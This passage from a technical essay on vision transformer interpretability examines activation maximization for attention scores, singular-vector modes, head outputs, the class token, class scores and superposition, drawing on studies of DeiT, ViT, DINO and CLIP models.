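Ottlik avoided that problem by maximizing scores in DeiT-S/16. The target was one entry of a head's score matrix before the softmax, for a chosen query patch and key patch. Ottlik expected this entry to have a privileged basis, which is reasonable because each entry belongs to a specific pair of tokens. But in the slides, Ottlik describes the results as "weird". In the examples from layers 2, 3 and 4 (numbered from 0), it was hard to tell which part of the image served the query and which served the key.

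A small example shows why a score is difficult to interpret. If $\theta$ is the angle between the query and the key, the score is

$$s = \frac{|q|\,|k|\cos\theta}{8}$$

Suppose both vectors have length 4 and the angle is 60 degrees, so the score is 1. The search can double it in several ways:

| Change | Query length | Key length | Angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 60° | 1 |
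| Lengthen the query | 8 | 4 | 60° | 2 |
| Lengthen the key | 4 | 8 | 60° | 2 |
| Turn either vector | 4 | 4 | 0° | 2 |
| A little of each | 5 | 5 | 50° | 2 |

Layer normalization fixes the length of the token but not of the query or key, because the weight matrices stretch some directions more than others. The search can therefore raise the score by lengthening either vector or by reducing the angle between them. Which of these happened can't be identified from the final score alone; it requires recording both lengths and the angle at the start and end of the run.

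The gradient has the same ambiguity:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{8}\left(k \cdot \frac{\partial q}{\partial x} + q \cdot \frac{\partial k}{\partial x}\right)$$

Maximizing an attention score pushes the query towards the current key and the key towards the current query. Both are initially computed from random noise, so each moves towards an arbitrary vector. By contrast, a feedforward neuron's input weights stay fixed during the search.

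A score can also have two opposite solutions, because reversing both the query and key vectors leaves their product unchanged. For example, a head might compare patches by brightness alone, with positive numbers for light patches and negative numbers for dark ones. Two light patches would give a high score, and so would two dark patches. Gradient ascent makes both numbers positive if the noise starts the query at 0.3 and the key at −0.1, but negative if it starts them at 0.1 and −0.3. Such heads are realistic, since *AttentionViz* (2023), a tool that plots queries and keys together, shows vision transformer heads that group patches by hue and brightness. Learned biases in the queries and keys can favour one solution, but the starting noise may still determine which one gradient ascent reaches.

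One way to remove the ambiguity is to hold one side fixed. If $q$ comes from a real photograph and doesn't change during the run, the score becomes an ordinary linear target for the key token. Ottlik lists a version of this, optimizing the key patch for a given query patch, as a next step.

### High scores and high attention

Ottlik wanted to find images that make a head "favor" one key patch. A high score doesn't guarantee this, because the patch's attention weight after the softmax also depends on the query's scores for all the other tokens. If the search raises a patch's score from 1 to 5 but also raises the class token's score from 4 to 8, the patch still gets only about 5 percent as much attention as the class token.

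Something like this seems to have happened in the early layers. Ottlik found that the class token tends to get a high weight by default, so high that some heads attend only to it for most inputs. A head may attend to nearby patches instead if it finds a suitable local feature. Even after optimization, a target key in a different patch from the query often scored lower than the class token or a local patch.

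The architecture makes a default of this kind easy to learn. In the first block, the class token's input is the same for every image, so its key is a constant vector. The model also adds a learned bias to every query, and the dot product of that bias with the class token's key raises or lowers the class token's attention score by the same amount at every patch.

To maximize attention itself, the objective can be the logarithm of the attention weight:

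$$\log A^h_{pr} = s^h_{pr} - \log \sum_t e^{s^h_{pt}}$$

Its derivative with respect to the query is $(k_r - \sum_t A_{pt}k_t)/8$, whereas the derivative of the raw score is $k_r/8$. The subtraction removes whatever the target key shares with the keys that already get attention. Adding the same vector to every key can raise the raw score but leaves all the attention weights unchanged, so it doesn't increase this objective. The objective still has the two-sided ambiguity of the raw score, and following its gradient may suppress the class token more than it builds a pattern at the target patch.

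### Equal and different positions

For head 0 in layer 2, Ottlik made a grid of images with positions 10, 20 and 30 as query and key in every combination. The images seemed to show one consistent pattern when the two positions were the same or close, and another when they differed. Other heads in the layer gave similar results. The grid covers only nine of the 38,809 pairs that each head has. All three positions are in the top three rows of the image, and no two are neighbours.

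When the query and key positions coincide, one token has to supply both vectors, which makes the target simpler. Suppose a head responds to direction $a$ in the query token and direction $b$ in the key token, with score $(u_p \cdot a)(u_r \cdot b)$, and all these vectors have length 1. With two tokens the highest possible score is 1. With a single token it is

$$\max_u\,(u \cdot a)(u \cdot b) = \frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2}$$

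where $\theta$ is now the angle between $a$ and $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are the same, one token can still reach 1, and the image should show the feature that the head matches. If they are at right angles, the best a single token can do is 0.5, halfway between the two directions. For a head that links wheels to car roofs, that could mean an unrecognizable blend of wheel and roof.

This makes coinciding positions most useful for heads that link similar tokens. Pan and colleagues found that such links are common in early layers, which Ottlik studied, and become less common with depth in many ViTs. In DeiT models, they become more common again in the last few layers. An image from a coinciding pair should therefore be hardest to interpret in the middle of the network.

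Ottlik also summed the score over positions while keeping the query and key positions equal. For head 2 in layer 1, this sometimes gave the same pattern as a single position. For head 1 in the same layer it didn't, and Ottlik warns that the summed image can't always be trusted. Possible reasons include different patches settling on opposite solutions, such as light in one region and dark in another, and dependence on position.

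Summing the query-key dot products over all pairs of positions, including each position with itself, would be a poor alternative. That sum equals the dot product of the total query and the total key, so it depends only on the average query and average key over the image. An image with a wheel in one corner and a roof in another would score no higher than any other image with the same averages.

In *Explainability Perspectives on a Vision Transformer*, an interactive article for the VISxAI visualization workshop, Marx, Kim and colleagues (2024) also adapted activation maximization to attention scores, to trace what heads focus on at different depths. They concluded that both heads and neurons shift to more complex patterns in deeper layers. Ghiasi and colleagues saw no such progression in queries and keys. Both results can be correct, because a score combines all 64 coordinates of a query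 and a key, while Ghiasi and colleagues targeted one coordinate of one vector. Marx and colleagues' conclusion is qualitative, and they caution against relying on any single explanation method.

### Singular vectors of the query-key product

Pan and colleagues break a head's score into simpler parts before interpreting it. The score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, splits that product into 64 *modes*:

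$$W^h_Q (W^h_K)^\top = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \sigma_n\, a_n b_n^\top, \qquad s^h_{pr} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=1}^{64} \sigma_n\,(u_p \cdot a_n)(u_r \cdot b_n)$$

Each mode pairs a query direction $a_n$ with a key direction $b_n$, and $\sigma_n$ is its strength. A token along $a_n$ has a nonzero score only with tokens that have a component along $b_n$. Unlike individual query and key coordinates, the modes don't change when the model uses a different basis for its queries and keys.

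Pan and colleagues didn't optimize images for the modes. They ranked ImageNet validation photographs by the product of the strongest query response and the strongest key response anywhere in the image. They then coloured the patches that match $a_n$ red and those that match $b_n$ cyan, which solves Ottlik's problem of telling the two sides apart. Early modes mostly showed colour or texture, and sometimes position. Some later ones were more specific:

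| Mode in a DINO model | Query side | Key side |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, head 4, mode 1 | Animal face | Eyes, nose and mouth |
| Layer 7, head 7, mode 9 | Lower part of a car | Upper part and wheels |
| Layer 8, head 9, mode 2 | Fish or another object in a hand | The person |
| Layer 10, head 10, mode 1 | Background | Food |

These are selected examples, but Pan and colleagues also tested the trend on 16 models. They used 2,001 images that each contain one odd object among a group of similar ones, and measured where tokens on an object attend. In most models, attention stayed mainly on the same kind of object in early layers and shifted increasingly to other objects or the background in later ones. This is a reason to expect two different images from a deep head, one for the query and one for the key.

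Activation maximization could produce images for $a_n$ and $b_n$ by maximizing $\sum_p u_p \cdot a_n$ and $\sum_p u_p \cdot b_n$ separately. The score is the same if both directions are reversed, so a full account of a mode also needs images for $-a_n$ and $-b_n$. No published study seems to have made such images. Both objectives are linear in the normalized tokens, so in the first blocks they need much less jitter than Ghiasi and colleagues used.

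Singular vectors also have limitations. If two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can turn their vectors into very different mixtures of each other, so each vector's image may not mean much on its own. The decomposition also forces all the query directions in a head to be perpendicular, although the features the head uses may not be. Finally, Pan and colleagues leave out the bias terms, arguing that they don't depend on the input, but the query bias multiplies the key, which does. The modes alone may therefore miss the class token's default advantage.

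Some modes respond mainly to position, and activation maximization is unlikely to produce a useful image for them. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates position from content by averaging the token at each position over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The positional part is the average at a given position minus the average over all positions, and the content part is what varies between photographs. Linear classifiers trained on the content part alone could not predict a patch's position better than chance, which suggests the separation works.

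In a supervised ViT-B/16 and in DINOv2-B/14, most of the interaction between queries and keys involved content, but individual modes tended to specialize, and some linked position to position. The positional part is by definition the same for every image, so a search on a purely positional mode can only exploit whatever slight sensitivity to content remains. Measuring how much a mode's score varies between photographs at a fixed pair of positions would identify these modes before any optimization.

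### Head outputs

No published study seems to have optimized images for the output of a single vision transformer head. Ghiasi and colleagues say they tried to visualize features of the attention layer "including" queries, keys and values, so they may have tried outputs too, but they show no images of outputs. Researchers have mostly studied heads using real data. For example, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic recently presented *HeadVis*, an interactive tool for language models, as a counterpart to the feature visualization tools used for neurons.

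A coordinate of the head output would have some of the same problems as a score. Each output is a weighted average of values, so the search can raise the values or move attention to tokens where the value is already high. Suppose one of the 197 tokens has a value of 4 in the chosen coordinate and the others have 0. With equal attention, the output is 0.02. If 90 percent of the attention goes to that token, the output is 3.6, although no value has changed. Freezing the attention weights during part of the run would separate the two effects.

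The 64 coordinates of a head output are as arbitrary as those of a value. The objective in the last row of the table of targets avoids this problem by projecting the output onto a chosen direction, but it does not specify which direction to choose.

CLIP represents images and text in a shared space, so its text vectors are a natural set of directions. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits CLIP's final image vector into the direct contributions of layers, heads and patches. If $c^h$ is the contribution of head $h$ at the class token, after CLIP's final projection, and $M(t)$ is the vector of a text $t$, then the dot product $M(t) \cdot c^h$ measures how far the head's contribution points in the direction of that text.

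Gandelsman and colleagues focused on the last four attention layers, which account for most of the direct effect on the image vector. Replacing the direct contributions of all the feedforward layers in ViT-L/14 with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25 to 74.12 percent. Feedforward neurons may still be important targets, because the test did not remove their influence on later attention layers.

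Their algorithm, TEXTSPAN, labels each head from a pool of 3,498 descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT. It finds the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images, removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. For many heads, the first few labels share a theme. In layer 22, the labels for head 1 included "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", while those for head 11 were mostly colours. Other heads seemed to specialize in counting, textures or places.

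With 60 descriptions per head and everything else replaced by averages, the model kept 72.77 percent accuracy. This result does not strongly support the labels, because each head has only 64 output dimensions and any 60 independent directions would cover nearly all of them. Comparing different pools is more informative. At every size from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT descriptions preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions did.

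Some labels also have causal evidence behind them. The Waterbirds dataset pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, and models often misclassify a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Gandelsman and colleagues took the heads they had labelled as responding to location and replaced their direct contributions with averages. This raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst group from 47.7 to 72.9 percent. Doing the same to ten random heads gave at most 57.7 percent in five trials.

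The labels would be straightforward to test with activation maximization, using $M(t) \cdot c^h$ as the objective. If the text is "An isosceles triangle" and the head is head 1 in layer 22, the image should contain triangles. The same text should also be tried on unrelated heads, because if every head produced triangles, they would reflect the text more than anything specific to head 1. Heads without a clear theme are harder to test. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that they may have no coherent role, may need descriptions missing from the pool, or may make sense only in combination with other heads.

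Later work has extended the labels to more models and to smaller parts of a head. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TEXTSPAN to six models and found larger ones generally easier to interpret. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that a model has too few heads for the number of concepts it learns, so each head must encode several. It divides the output of a convolutional CLIP model into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one attention head.

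For vision transformers, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, divide each head by applying singular value decomposition to the product of its value and output matrices. If $c_n$ is the direction that the head reads from each token in mode $n$, $d_n$ is the direction it writes to the stream, and $\tau_n$ is the strength, then

$$(o^h_p W^h_O) \cdot d_n = \tau_n \sum_r A^h_{pr}\,(u_r \cdot c_n)$$

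Projecting the head output onto $d_n$ thus gives a weighted sum of how strongly each token matches $c_n$. Maximizing $\sum_r u_r \cdot c_n$ instead would leave out this head's attention weights and show only what the mode reads. Gentile and colleagues include layer normalization's learned scale in the matrices, while Pan and colleagues measure tokens after that scale, so anyone using either set of directions as targets has to follow the convention used to derive them.

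Gentile and colleagues also interpreted directions without synthesizing images. They described each direction as a combination of a few text concepts and used no photographs. In ViT-L/14, the strongest mode of head 8 in layer 23 was described by "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and that of head 7 in layer 22 by concepts related to winter clothing and bare trees. Their algorithm favours concepts that resemble those it has already chosen, which partly explains why the lists look so coherent.

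Activation maximization could check such a list without text. If maximizing the reading direction of the "red" mode produces a red image, that would support the description. The search would have to omit the random colour shifts in Ghiasi and colleagues' recipe, because they would work against a target that depends on colour.

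## The class token and class scores as targets

The classifier in ViT-B/16 reads only the class token after block 12, which makes that token an obvious candidate for activation maximization. There are four different targets to choose from:

| Target | Objective |
|---|---|
| Coordinate $i$ of the class token after block $l$ | $z^{\text{cls}}_{l,i}$ |
| Feedforward neuron $i$ at the class token | $h_{l,\text{cls},i}$ |
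| Class score (logit) for class $k$ | $w_k \cdot \text{LN}(z^{\text{cls}}_{12}) + b_k$ |
| Direction $d$ in the image embedding | $d \cdot e(x) / \lvert e(x)\rvert$ |

Here $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the final linear layer's weights and bias for class $k$. The image embedding $e(x)$ is the vector that a model such as CLIP outputs for the whole image. In CLIP's vision transformers, it is the final class token after normalization and a learned projection.

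A neuron at the class token and a class score are each a single number, so there is nothing to combine over positions. The smoothing penalty still needs adjusting. If the class token attends equally to all 197 tokens, each patch supplies only about 1/197 of the class token's input, so the gradient at each patch is on the scale of a mean rather than a sum. The penalty weight $\lambda$ in Ghiasi and colleagues' recipe would then be far too strong for a neuron at the class token.

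### The class token in the first block

Before block 1, the class token is a learned vector plus a learned position embedding:

$$z^{\text{cls}}_0 = x_{\text{class}} + E_{\text{pos},0}, \qquad \frac{\partial z^{\text{cls}}_0}{\partial x} = 0$$

The class token's embedding at the input to block 1 is the same for every image, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is zero and gradient ascent cannot optimize it. The same is true of the class token's query, key and value in block 1, because they are computed from that embedding alone.

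The class token's query is constant in block 1, so its score with patch $r$ is the dot product of the patch's normalized token with a fixed vector, plus a constant. This avoids the ambiguity of scores between two patches, where both sides change during the search. Each coordinate of a head's output at the class token is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the highest value at any token. Repeated texture is an easy solution because the output gets close to this limit when every patch reaches that value, even if attention doesn't change.

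Consistent with this, Ottlik's class-token images from the first block of DeiT-S/16 show general textures and neon patterns. Different neurons gave similar patterns when the diversity term was on, possibly because all neurons at the class token's position receive image information through the same six attention heads. The diversity term could also have added patterns itself.

The class token keeps changing slowly after the first block. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the length of each token's vector in the skip connection with the length of what each layer adds. In the first half of ViT-B/16, the skip connection dominated for the class token, while the layers contributed much more to the patch tokens. This pattern reversed in the second half.

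A neuron at an early class token therefore receives an input that may hardly vary between images, which can make the silent-neuron problem worse. Suppose a neuron's input to GELU averages −1.5. If random alterations make that input vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average GELU derivative is +0.02, so the search correctly raises the input. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the average derivative is −0.11, so the search lowers it instead.

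### Keeping the class token apart until the last block

Ghiasi and colleagues tested how much ViT-B/16 depends on its class token before the last block. In blocks 1 to 11, they let patches attend only to other patches. They separately ran the class token through the network without an image, which gave a constant vector, and inserted that vector at block 12, where the class token and patches could attend to each other as usual. They did not retrain the model.

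In a second test, they left the network intact but applied the final linear layer to one patch token at a time instead of the class token, again without retraining. These are the accuracies on the ImageNet validation set:

| Setting | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| Class token kept apart until block 12 | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| Linear layer reads one patch, average over patches | 75.75% | 90.99% |
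| Linear layer reads one patch, best patch | 80.16% | 95.65% |

Isolating the class token lowered top-1 accuracy by only 5.59 percentage points. Some of that loss may be unrelated to information in the class token, because the change also stopped the patches from attending to it. Early heads that normally attend almost only to the class token, like those Ottlik found in DeiT-S/16, would have had to attend elsewhere.

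Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the class token collects global information mostly in the last layer. The test shows that the last block can collect most of what the classifier needs, but the class token could already hold some of that information in earlier layers if the patches hold it too. Raghu and colleagues found evidence of this in ViT-B/32. They trained linear classifiers on the tokens at each depth. Until the last several layers, classifiers trained on the class token did about as well as those trained on the average of all tokens, and after that they did better.

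A coordinate of the class token in block 6 may therefore respond to something recognizable. But an image optimized for that coordinate would show little about how ViT-B/16 classifies photographs, because the network can reach 78.61 percent accuracy without any image information in that token. Nobody seems to have published a systematic set of images for class-token coordinates in middle layers, so we don't know how legible such images would be.

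### Patch tokens after the last block

The single-patch results suggest that the last block gives every patch token much the same information about the image's class. Training helps explain this, because the classifier reads only the class token from block 12, and so only that token's errors train the block's feedforward layer and queries. The block applies the same weights to the patch tokens, so a patch whose query resembles the class token's collects similar information.

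Ghiasi and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons respond only to local content. For each neuron, they took the photographs that activated it most and called a patch active if the neuron's value there exceeded 0.5. They blacked out the inactive patches and then a growing share of the active ones. If the neuron responds only to local content, blacking out half of its active patches should leave about half of them active. They saw this proportional decline in every layer except the last.

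One neuron in the last layer responds to shopping carts, but its activation map is fairly uniform across the photograph instead of picking out the cart. We therefore can't use the map to confirm what the neuron detects, as we could with the map for the gravel neuron in layer 5. Summing over patches also mostly repeats one measurement. It is better to measure a last-block feedforward neuron at the class token, the only position where its value affects the prediction.

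### The disagreement over localization

Ghiasi and colleagues say their results contradict those of Raghu and colleagues, who reported that patch tokens stay localized even in the final block. Raghu and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of vectors arrange the same images. They found that final-block tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to the input patch at their own position. Tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches.

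These findings can both be true because CKA depends on the whole token, while the classifier uses only certain directions in it. If a token has a local component of length 10 and a perpendicular class component of length 3, the local component will dominate the similarity, but a linear layer can still recover the class from the smaller component.

The conflict is more direct in another experiment, in which Raghu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on individual patch tokens of ViT-B/32. The classifiers did poorly, even at the last layer. But each learned from only ten labelled photographs per class, so it may have struggled to separate the class from the local content, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues used a linear layer that had already learned the class directions. Raghu and colleagues also pretrained their model on JFT-300M, a much larger photograph collection than ImageNet, while Ghiasi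 and colleagues used a public ViT-B/16 with an ImageNet classifier. Running both tests on the same model would show which difference matters.

Ghiasi and colleagues' results are more useful for choosing targets in ViT-B/16 because they come from the model the team visualized and include individual neurons. They don't show that every ViT mixes its tokens in the last block.

Raghu and colleagues also trained a ViT with global average pooling, which replaces the class token with the average of the final patch tokens. Localization was much weaker in this model, and a single token from the last layer classified images about as well as all the tokens together. That makes sense because average pooling trains every final token to help with classification. Ghiasi and colleagues' results suggest that tokens can mix information this way without pooling, though pooling may encourage it.

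Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers classify about equally well with a class token or average pooling, once each design has a suitable learning rate. The choice still matters for activation maximization. In a model with average pooling, the patch tokens after the last block affect the prediction, so summing a last-block neuron's activation over patches is a sensible objective.

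### Differences between models

The last block's role also depends on model size. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) compared the class token at each layer of DINOv2 with its final value. In the small, base and large models, the similarity jumped at the last layer. In the giant model, with 1.1 billion parameters, it rose more smoothly, and the class token was already close to its final value by the second-to-last layer.

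Lappe and Giese compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which a few extreme coordinates can dominate, as they show for register tokens. But they also separated the last attention layer's output into contributions from the patches and from the skip connection, and in the giant model most of it came from the skip connection. You should therefore learn more about the final embedding from an image optimized for a late class-token coordinate in the giant model than in the smaller ones.

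The same coordinate can also play different roles in the class token and the patch tokens. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, compared the class token with the patch tokens before and after the layer normalization that precedes attention. In the DINOv2 and DeiT-III models they studied, normalization reduced the similarity between the class token and the patches to around zero or below, while the patches stayed similar to one another. The class token and the patches had large values in different coordinates, and this difference grew with depth. An image optimized for coordinate 300 of the class token therefore needn't resemble one optimized for coordinate 300 summed over the patches.

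Marouani and colleagues gave the class token its own normalization layers, which improved segmentation from the patch tokens by 1.1 points on average. In such a model, a feedforward neuron that applies the same weights to class and patch tokens still receives differently scaled inputs from each, which is another reason to visualize them separately.

### Class scores

A class score and a class-token coordinate both come from one token, but the class score can give a recognizable image. One reason is that the classifier computes the score along a direction $w_k$, which training adjusts so that photographs of class $k$ score high and other photographs score low. A single coordinate contributes to all 1,000 class scores, with a different weight in each, so its image may combine evidence for many unrelated classes.

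By block 12, the patch tokens contain whatever the earlier layers have detected, and the class token can collect it from all of them through attention. The gradient of a class score passes back through that attention to every patch and through the feedforward neurons in earlier blocks. If some of those neurons detect fur, ears and whiskers, the score for a cat can depend on all of them.

The objective can be the logit itself or the logarithm of the class's probability after the softmax, $\log p_k$. Writing $y$ for the normalized class token, the gradients are

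$$\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_k}{\partial y} = w_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial y} = w_k - \sum_j p_j w_j$$

Maximizing the logit for "tabby cat" can also raise the logits of other cats, whereas maximizing the log-probability favours whatever distinguishes a tabby from the classes to which the network currently assigns high probability. The gradient of the log-probability shrinks as $p_k$ approaches 1, so the search may slow down. Fel and colleagues maximize logits, while *Plug-In Inversion* minimizes cross-entropy, which is the same as maximizing $\log p_k$.

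In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi and colleagues build the image in seven stages of 400 steps each. They optimize a small patch, then repeatedly enlarge it, surround it with fresh noise and optimize again. A class score doesn't specify where the object should be, and in tests on a ResNet-50 without this procedure, parts of the object scattered towards the edges. They chose the settings on a ResNet-50 and used them unchanged on ViTs, except that they used fewer altered copies per step because of memory limits.

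They made one image per class from ViT-B/32 and gave the images to other pretrained classifiers, which chose the intended class 77.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 35.2 percent for DeepDream, an older method that uses smoothing penalties. But DeepDream did slightly better on ResMLP, a network without attention, with 51.3 percent to 49.2. Agreement between classifiers doesn't guarantee that people can recognize the object, and Fel and colleagues' participants found a ViT's class scores harder to interpret than those of two convolutional networks.

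Class scores are a useful control because the researcher knows what the image should contain. If a recipe can't produce a recognizable volcano from the volcano score, its failure on a query coordinate in the same model is little evidence about queries. *Plug-In Inversion* shows that gradient ascent can work through all the blocks of a ViT, so depth alone doesn't explain the poor images from deep stream coordinates. It isn't a clean control for those failures, though, because its method ran for 2,800 steps and built the image in stages, whereas the later recipe ran for 400 steps at full size.

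A recognizable class image doesn't show which component produced the pattern. An image of a volcano, for example, could come from one specialized neuron or from hundreds that each respond to smoke, slopes or glowing rock.

### Reconstructing an image from its class token

The approach that Fel and colleagues used to match a photograph's activations, known as *feature inversion*, also works on the class token alone. If $z^*$ is the photograph's class token, the squared distance to minimize is

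$$\lvert z^{\text{cls}}(x) - z^* \rvert^2 = \lvert z^{\text{cls}}(x) \rvert^2 - 2\, z^{\text{cls}}(x) \cdot z^* + \lvert z^* \rvert^2$$

The last term is constant, so inversion is activation maximization along the direction $z^*$, with a penalty on the token's length that stops the search from overshooting.

In *Splicing ViT Features for Semantic Appearance Transfer*, Tumanyan, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2022) generated images to match a photograph's class token in DINO, a ViT trained without labels. Optimizing the pixels directly failed, so they used a *deep image prior*, in which a small convolutional network generates the image and its weights are adjusted instead of the pixels. Matching class tokens from early layers produced local textures, while matching those from deeper layers produced recognizable parts of objects. Repeated runs on the same photograph produced similar content in different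 arrangements, with parts stretched, deformed or flipped.

The class token in DINO therefore holds useful information well before the last layer. This is compatible with Ghiasi and colleagues' isolation test, even setting aside the difference in training, because inversion shows what a token contains, while the isolation test measures how well the network works without it. The inversion result also doesn't show that individual class-token coordinates are interpretable, since matching a photograph uses all of them at once.

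The keys are an example of that difference. Tumanyan and colleagues reconstructed the original photograph, including its layout, from the patch keys of DINO's last layer, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues got only noise when they targeted single key coordinates in a supervised ViT.

*Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) repeats the class-token experiment on a DINOv2 model with registers. The reconstruction of a dog photograph recovers texture and general content but not the dog's pose or position. The paper attributes this to training, which penalizes changes in the class token when an image is cropped or flipped. A class-token target in such a model is therefore a poor way to study features that depend on position.

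The method doesn't work on every model. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that deep-image-prior reconstructions from CLIP ViT-L/14 features are unstable and often come out as a single flat colour, whichever layer the features come from. A flat image could mean that the search failed, not that the features contain no information.

### Directions in the image embedding

Activation maximization can optimize an image to bring its CLIP embedding closer to that of a text instead of a photograph. The objective is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, so any phrase can replace a class label. The full image embedding includes the effects of every layer, unlike the attention-head contributions that Gandelsman and colleagues compared with text.

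*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) uses this kind of objective to generate pictures in a range of styles, and optimizes each image against three CLIP models at once. It also adds weighted phrases that push the image towards or away from certain properties. "Optical Character Recognition" and "multiple exposure" each have a weight of −0.3, to discourage written text and stacked images respectively. A phrase about high-quality 3D rendering has a weight of +0.3.

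These additions help make the pictures attractive but weaken them as evidence about any one model. A pattern that raises the score in only one of the three models gains less than one that works in all three, even though the first could be what a researcher wants to find. The extra phrases also suppress unwanted solutions that may be informative. For example, an image that scores high for "volcano" by spelling out the word shows something real about CLIP. To study a particular vision transformer, it is better to optimize against that model alone and leave out the style phrases, even if the pictures look worse.

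## Why feedforward neurons give more legible images

A class score measures an image along a direction learned to identify that class, which helps explain why maximizing the score can give a recognizable picture. Feedforward neurons may give legible images for a similar reason. A nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so training can favor neurons that are individually meaningful. Nothing comparable acts on the separate coordinates of a query, key, value or patch token. Ghiasi and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that the feedforward layer has more dimensions.

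Both explanations fit ViT-B/16, where the feedforward layer is both the widest layer and the one with the nonlinearity. To tell them apart, we need models with other widths, or experiments that change the coordinates but not the width.

### Superposition

Ghiasi and colleagues think activation maximization fails on queries, keys and values because a ViT compresses so much information into 768 numbers per token that its features get mixed together. They think the network keeps these features separate in the feedforward layer, which has 3,072 numbers.

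Superposition, the storage of more features than there are coordinates, works as long as few features are present at once. Each feature gets its own direction, although the directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, three features fit into two coordinates if fur is stored as (0.87, 0.5), gravel as (−0.87, 0.5) and sky as (0, −1). Now add three neurons, each of which takes the dot product of the token with one feature's direction and applies GELU:

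| Patch contains | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Fur neuron | Gravel neuron | Sky neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.84 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Gravel | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| Sky | 0 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| Fur and gravel | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.16 |

Maximizing coordinate 2 gives a mixture of fur and gravel, because the mixture scores 1 and either one alone scores 0.5. Maximizing the fur neuron gives fur alone, because adding gravel lowers the neuron's activation from 0.84 to 0.35. This is the effect Ghiasi and colleagues refer to.

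The problem with coordinate 2 comes from the direction of the axes, not from crowding. If we turn the axes by 30 degrees, fur becomes (1, 0), gravel becomes (−0.5, 0.87) and sky becomes (−0.5, −0.87). There are still three features in two coordinates, but maximizing coordinate 1 now favours fur alone and maximizing coordinate 2 favours gravel, which leaves only sky without a coordinate of its own.

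A coordinate can also mix several features when a token has more coordinates than features. If 500 features point in random directions in a 768-number token, a feature's typical weight in any one coordinate is $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. The largest of the 500 weights will be about 0.11 and the second largest about 0.10, so no single feature dominates the coordinate. With 3,000 features, the largest weight rises only to about 0.13. Width therefore limits how many features can have their own coordinate, but whether any do depends on how the features line up with the coordinates.

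### Neurons as directions in the token

Before GELU, the value of neuron $i$ at patch $p$ is

$$t_{p,i} = w_i \cdot u'_p + b_i$$

where $w_i$ is a row of 768 learned weights and $u'_p$ is the normalized token. A neuron is thus a direction in the same 768-number space whose own axes gave such poor images in deep layers. Query, key and value coordinates are directions in a normalized token too.

All 3,072 pre-GELU values depend on only 768 numbers, so widening the token doesn't by itself add information. This makes it hard to argue that feedforward neurons give more legible images because the layer holds more information. GELU then suppresses the negative values that come from unrelated features, as in the table, but it acts after the weights have set the direction each neuron responds to.

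A weaker version of the width explanation is still plausible. With 3,072 rows of weights instead of 768, the network can have separate rows for many more features. If this explanation is right, a model with fewer neurons should have more neurons that respond to a mix of features.

### DeiT-Tiny

DeiT-Tiny provides a rough test of the effect of width. Its tokens have 192 numbers and its feedforward layers have 768 neurons, the same as the token width that Ghiasi and colleagues consider too small in ViT-B. But they include feedforward features from DeiT-Tiny among their published visualizations. So a width of 768 isn't enough on its own to make images illegible, unless these pictures are rare exceptions. We can't rule that out, because nobody scored the pictures and the appendix doesn't give the share of neurons that produced good ones.

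One could defend this explanation by arguing that the ratio matters. A small model may learn fewer features, so 768 neurons could be enough for DeiT-Tiny even though 768 coordinates are too few for ViT-B. The feedforward layer is four times as wide as the token in both models and in the DeiT-S/16 that Ottlik studied, which has 384-number tokens and 1,536 neurons.

This version can't be ruled out, but it isn't very informative without an independent count of features. The ratio would explain the difference in legibility if ViT-B has 2,500 features and DeiT-Tiny has 600, but not if both have 2,500, because DeiT-Tiny's neurons would then be as crowded as ViT-B's token coordinates. Both models sort photographs into the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it's not obvious that the smaller one needs only a quarter as many features. These models also can't be used to separate the two explanations, because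 the layer that is four times as wide always has the GELU.

Convolutional networks fit the width explanation less well. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that human raters accepted descriptions of 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The descriptions came from the image patches that activate each unit most, not from optimized images, but the result shows that a layer much narrower than 768 can have mostly interpretable units.

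Width also doesn't explain differences between tensors of the same size. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that early token coordinates gave roughly meaningful images because early layers have few features to store. But queries, keys and values also have 768 numbers, and their early images were as noisy as their deep ones. The heavy jitter in the recipe may account for some of that noise in the first block.

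### What happens when a layer gets wider

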